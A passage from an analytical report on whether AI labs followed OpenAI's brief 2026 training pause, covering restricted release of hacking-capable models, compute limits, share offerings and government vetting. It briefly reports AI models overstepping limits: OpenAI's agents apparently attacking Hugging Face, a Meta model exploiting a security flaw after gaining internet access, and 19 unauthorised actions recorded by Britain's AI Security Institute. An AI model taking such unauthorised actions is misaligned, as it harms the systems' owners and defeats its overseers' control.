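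It is harder to say whether customers left. Businesses that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July could still use it in August, so any losses were probably small. In the best example of a customer turning elsewhere, Hugging Face was fighting off OpenAI's agents when Anthropic's Claude refused to help with what looked like hacking, so it used an open Chinese model instead. In that case, strict safeguards on a model already on sale sent a customer to a follower.

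### Rivals adopted restricted access

The labs became more alike in how they released models that are good at hacking. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected defenders. In September, OpenAI sold Astra to the public but limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group that included the US government and companies protecting critical systems. Google offered a security version of Gemini 3.8 Flash through Fairwind, a programme for governments, infrastructure operators and makers of widely used software. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*, Meta held back the strongest setting of Muse Spark 1.3 for extra safety tests, though some partners could already try it.

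This could be imitation, but each lab also had its own reasons. OpenAI had been adding safeguards against misuse since February, when it released its first model with a High rating for hacking. A company whose model can break into other people's computers has an obvious interest in knowing who is using it. A lab also gives up much less by restricting access than by slowing development, because it keeps most of its sales and all of its research. A leader can therefore expect more rivals to do the same if it holds back a dangerous feature than if it stops training.

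### Why did the frontier seem to stall?

In mid-August, Siegler described the AI industry as "sort of paused" at the frontier. The top of the index fits his description, with a best score of 60 on 10 July and 61 when Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) came out on 5 August. Siegler lists several possible causes besides genuine fear, including a shortage of computing power, the cost of racing just before a share offering, and the government's plan to vet new models.

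Scarce computing power explains Google's behaviour fairly well. Changes to Flash models need fewer chips than changes to Pro models, so several teams could test ideas on Flash at the same time, and Google said its supply was still constrained. Scarcity may also explain part of Anthropic's caution in the spring, but it explains OpenAI's pause poorly. A lab that simply lacked chips would have little reason to add 20% to the cost of running its research models. OpenAI had also said it was waiting for new security rules, and it restarted its large run once they were in place.

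The planned share offerings could have encouraged the labs either to pause or to keep going. Another break-in would frighten investors, but so would a long gap between models. Anthropic had already filed for its offering and didn't pause, although the same investors would judge both companies. Some of Anthropic's existing investors wanted Dario Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, according to a report by The Information cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. So an approaching share sale can't be enough to make a lab pause, though it may have affected how OpenAI presented its decision.

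Government vetting is harder to dismiss. Officials briefed some companies on a voluntary review process in the first week of August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that officials hadn't decided how long a review would take or what counted as a state-of-the-art model. A lab that had nearly finished such a model had reason to wait for the answers, while a lab a few months behind could hope the process wouldn't apply to it. Vetting could have slowed the leaders without slowing the followers, even if neither group considered what the other was doing.

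Still, the accident best explains the timing of OpenAI's pause. OpenAI stopped training runs right afterward, and vetting of public releases gives a lab no reason to do that. OpenAI's safety rules, first published in 2023, also required it to act once it suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level. The wider lull probably had no single cause, and it barely existed outside the top few places. Moonshot, Meta, xAI and Google all released new models between 10 July and mid-August.

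### How much can a few weeks show?

Suppose a follower is 12 weeks behind and the leader stops completely for two weeks. If the follower keeps its pace, it ends up 10 weeks behind. If it works a fifth faster during those two weeks, it gains less than three extra days. That difference is too small for any index to detect, and a company can move a launch by three days for many other reasons. The absence of a visible response is therefore weak evidence about whether followers would speed up during a six-month pause.

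Rivals also learned about OpenAI's pause late. An OpenAI employee said at a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research", but OpenAI published the length of the two-week pause only after it had ended, when other labs could no longer match it. They could still have responded to the hold on OpenAI's largest run, which they heard about on 18 August, but it lasted only ten more days. Anthropic announced its restriction of Mythos at the start, which gave rivals nine weeks to respond, but the restriction delayed a product, so they had no slowdown in development to match.

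OpenAI also held back during a summer when every lab had new reasons to be careful. Meta admitted on 6 August that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after an outside testing company accidentally gave the model internet access, Fortune (2026) reports. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its tests. American lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office (2026). If Meta or Anthropic had slowed down in August, nobody could have told whether they were following OpenAI or reacting to their own accidents.

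Meta and Anthropic both kept releasing models, although each had a rival's example, an accident of its own and pressure from Washington as reasons for caution. The shared alarm makes this result more informative. Their models were already in development, which partly excuses the releases, but a company can always delay a launch, as OpenAI did with Astra. Meta did so only for the strongest setting of one model. A short pause by one leading lab, with no request that others join it, evidently wasn't enough to make its rivals stop.
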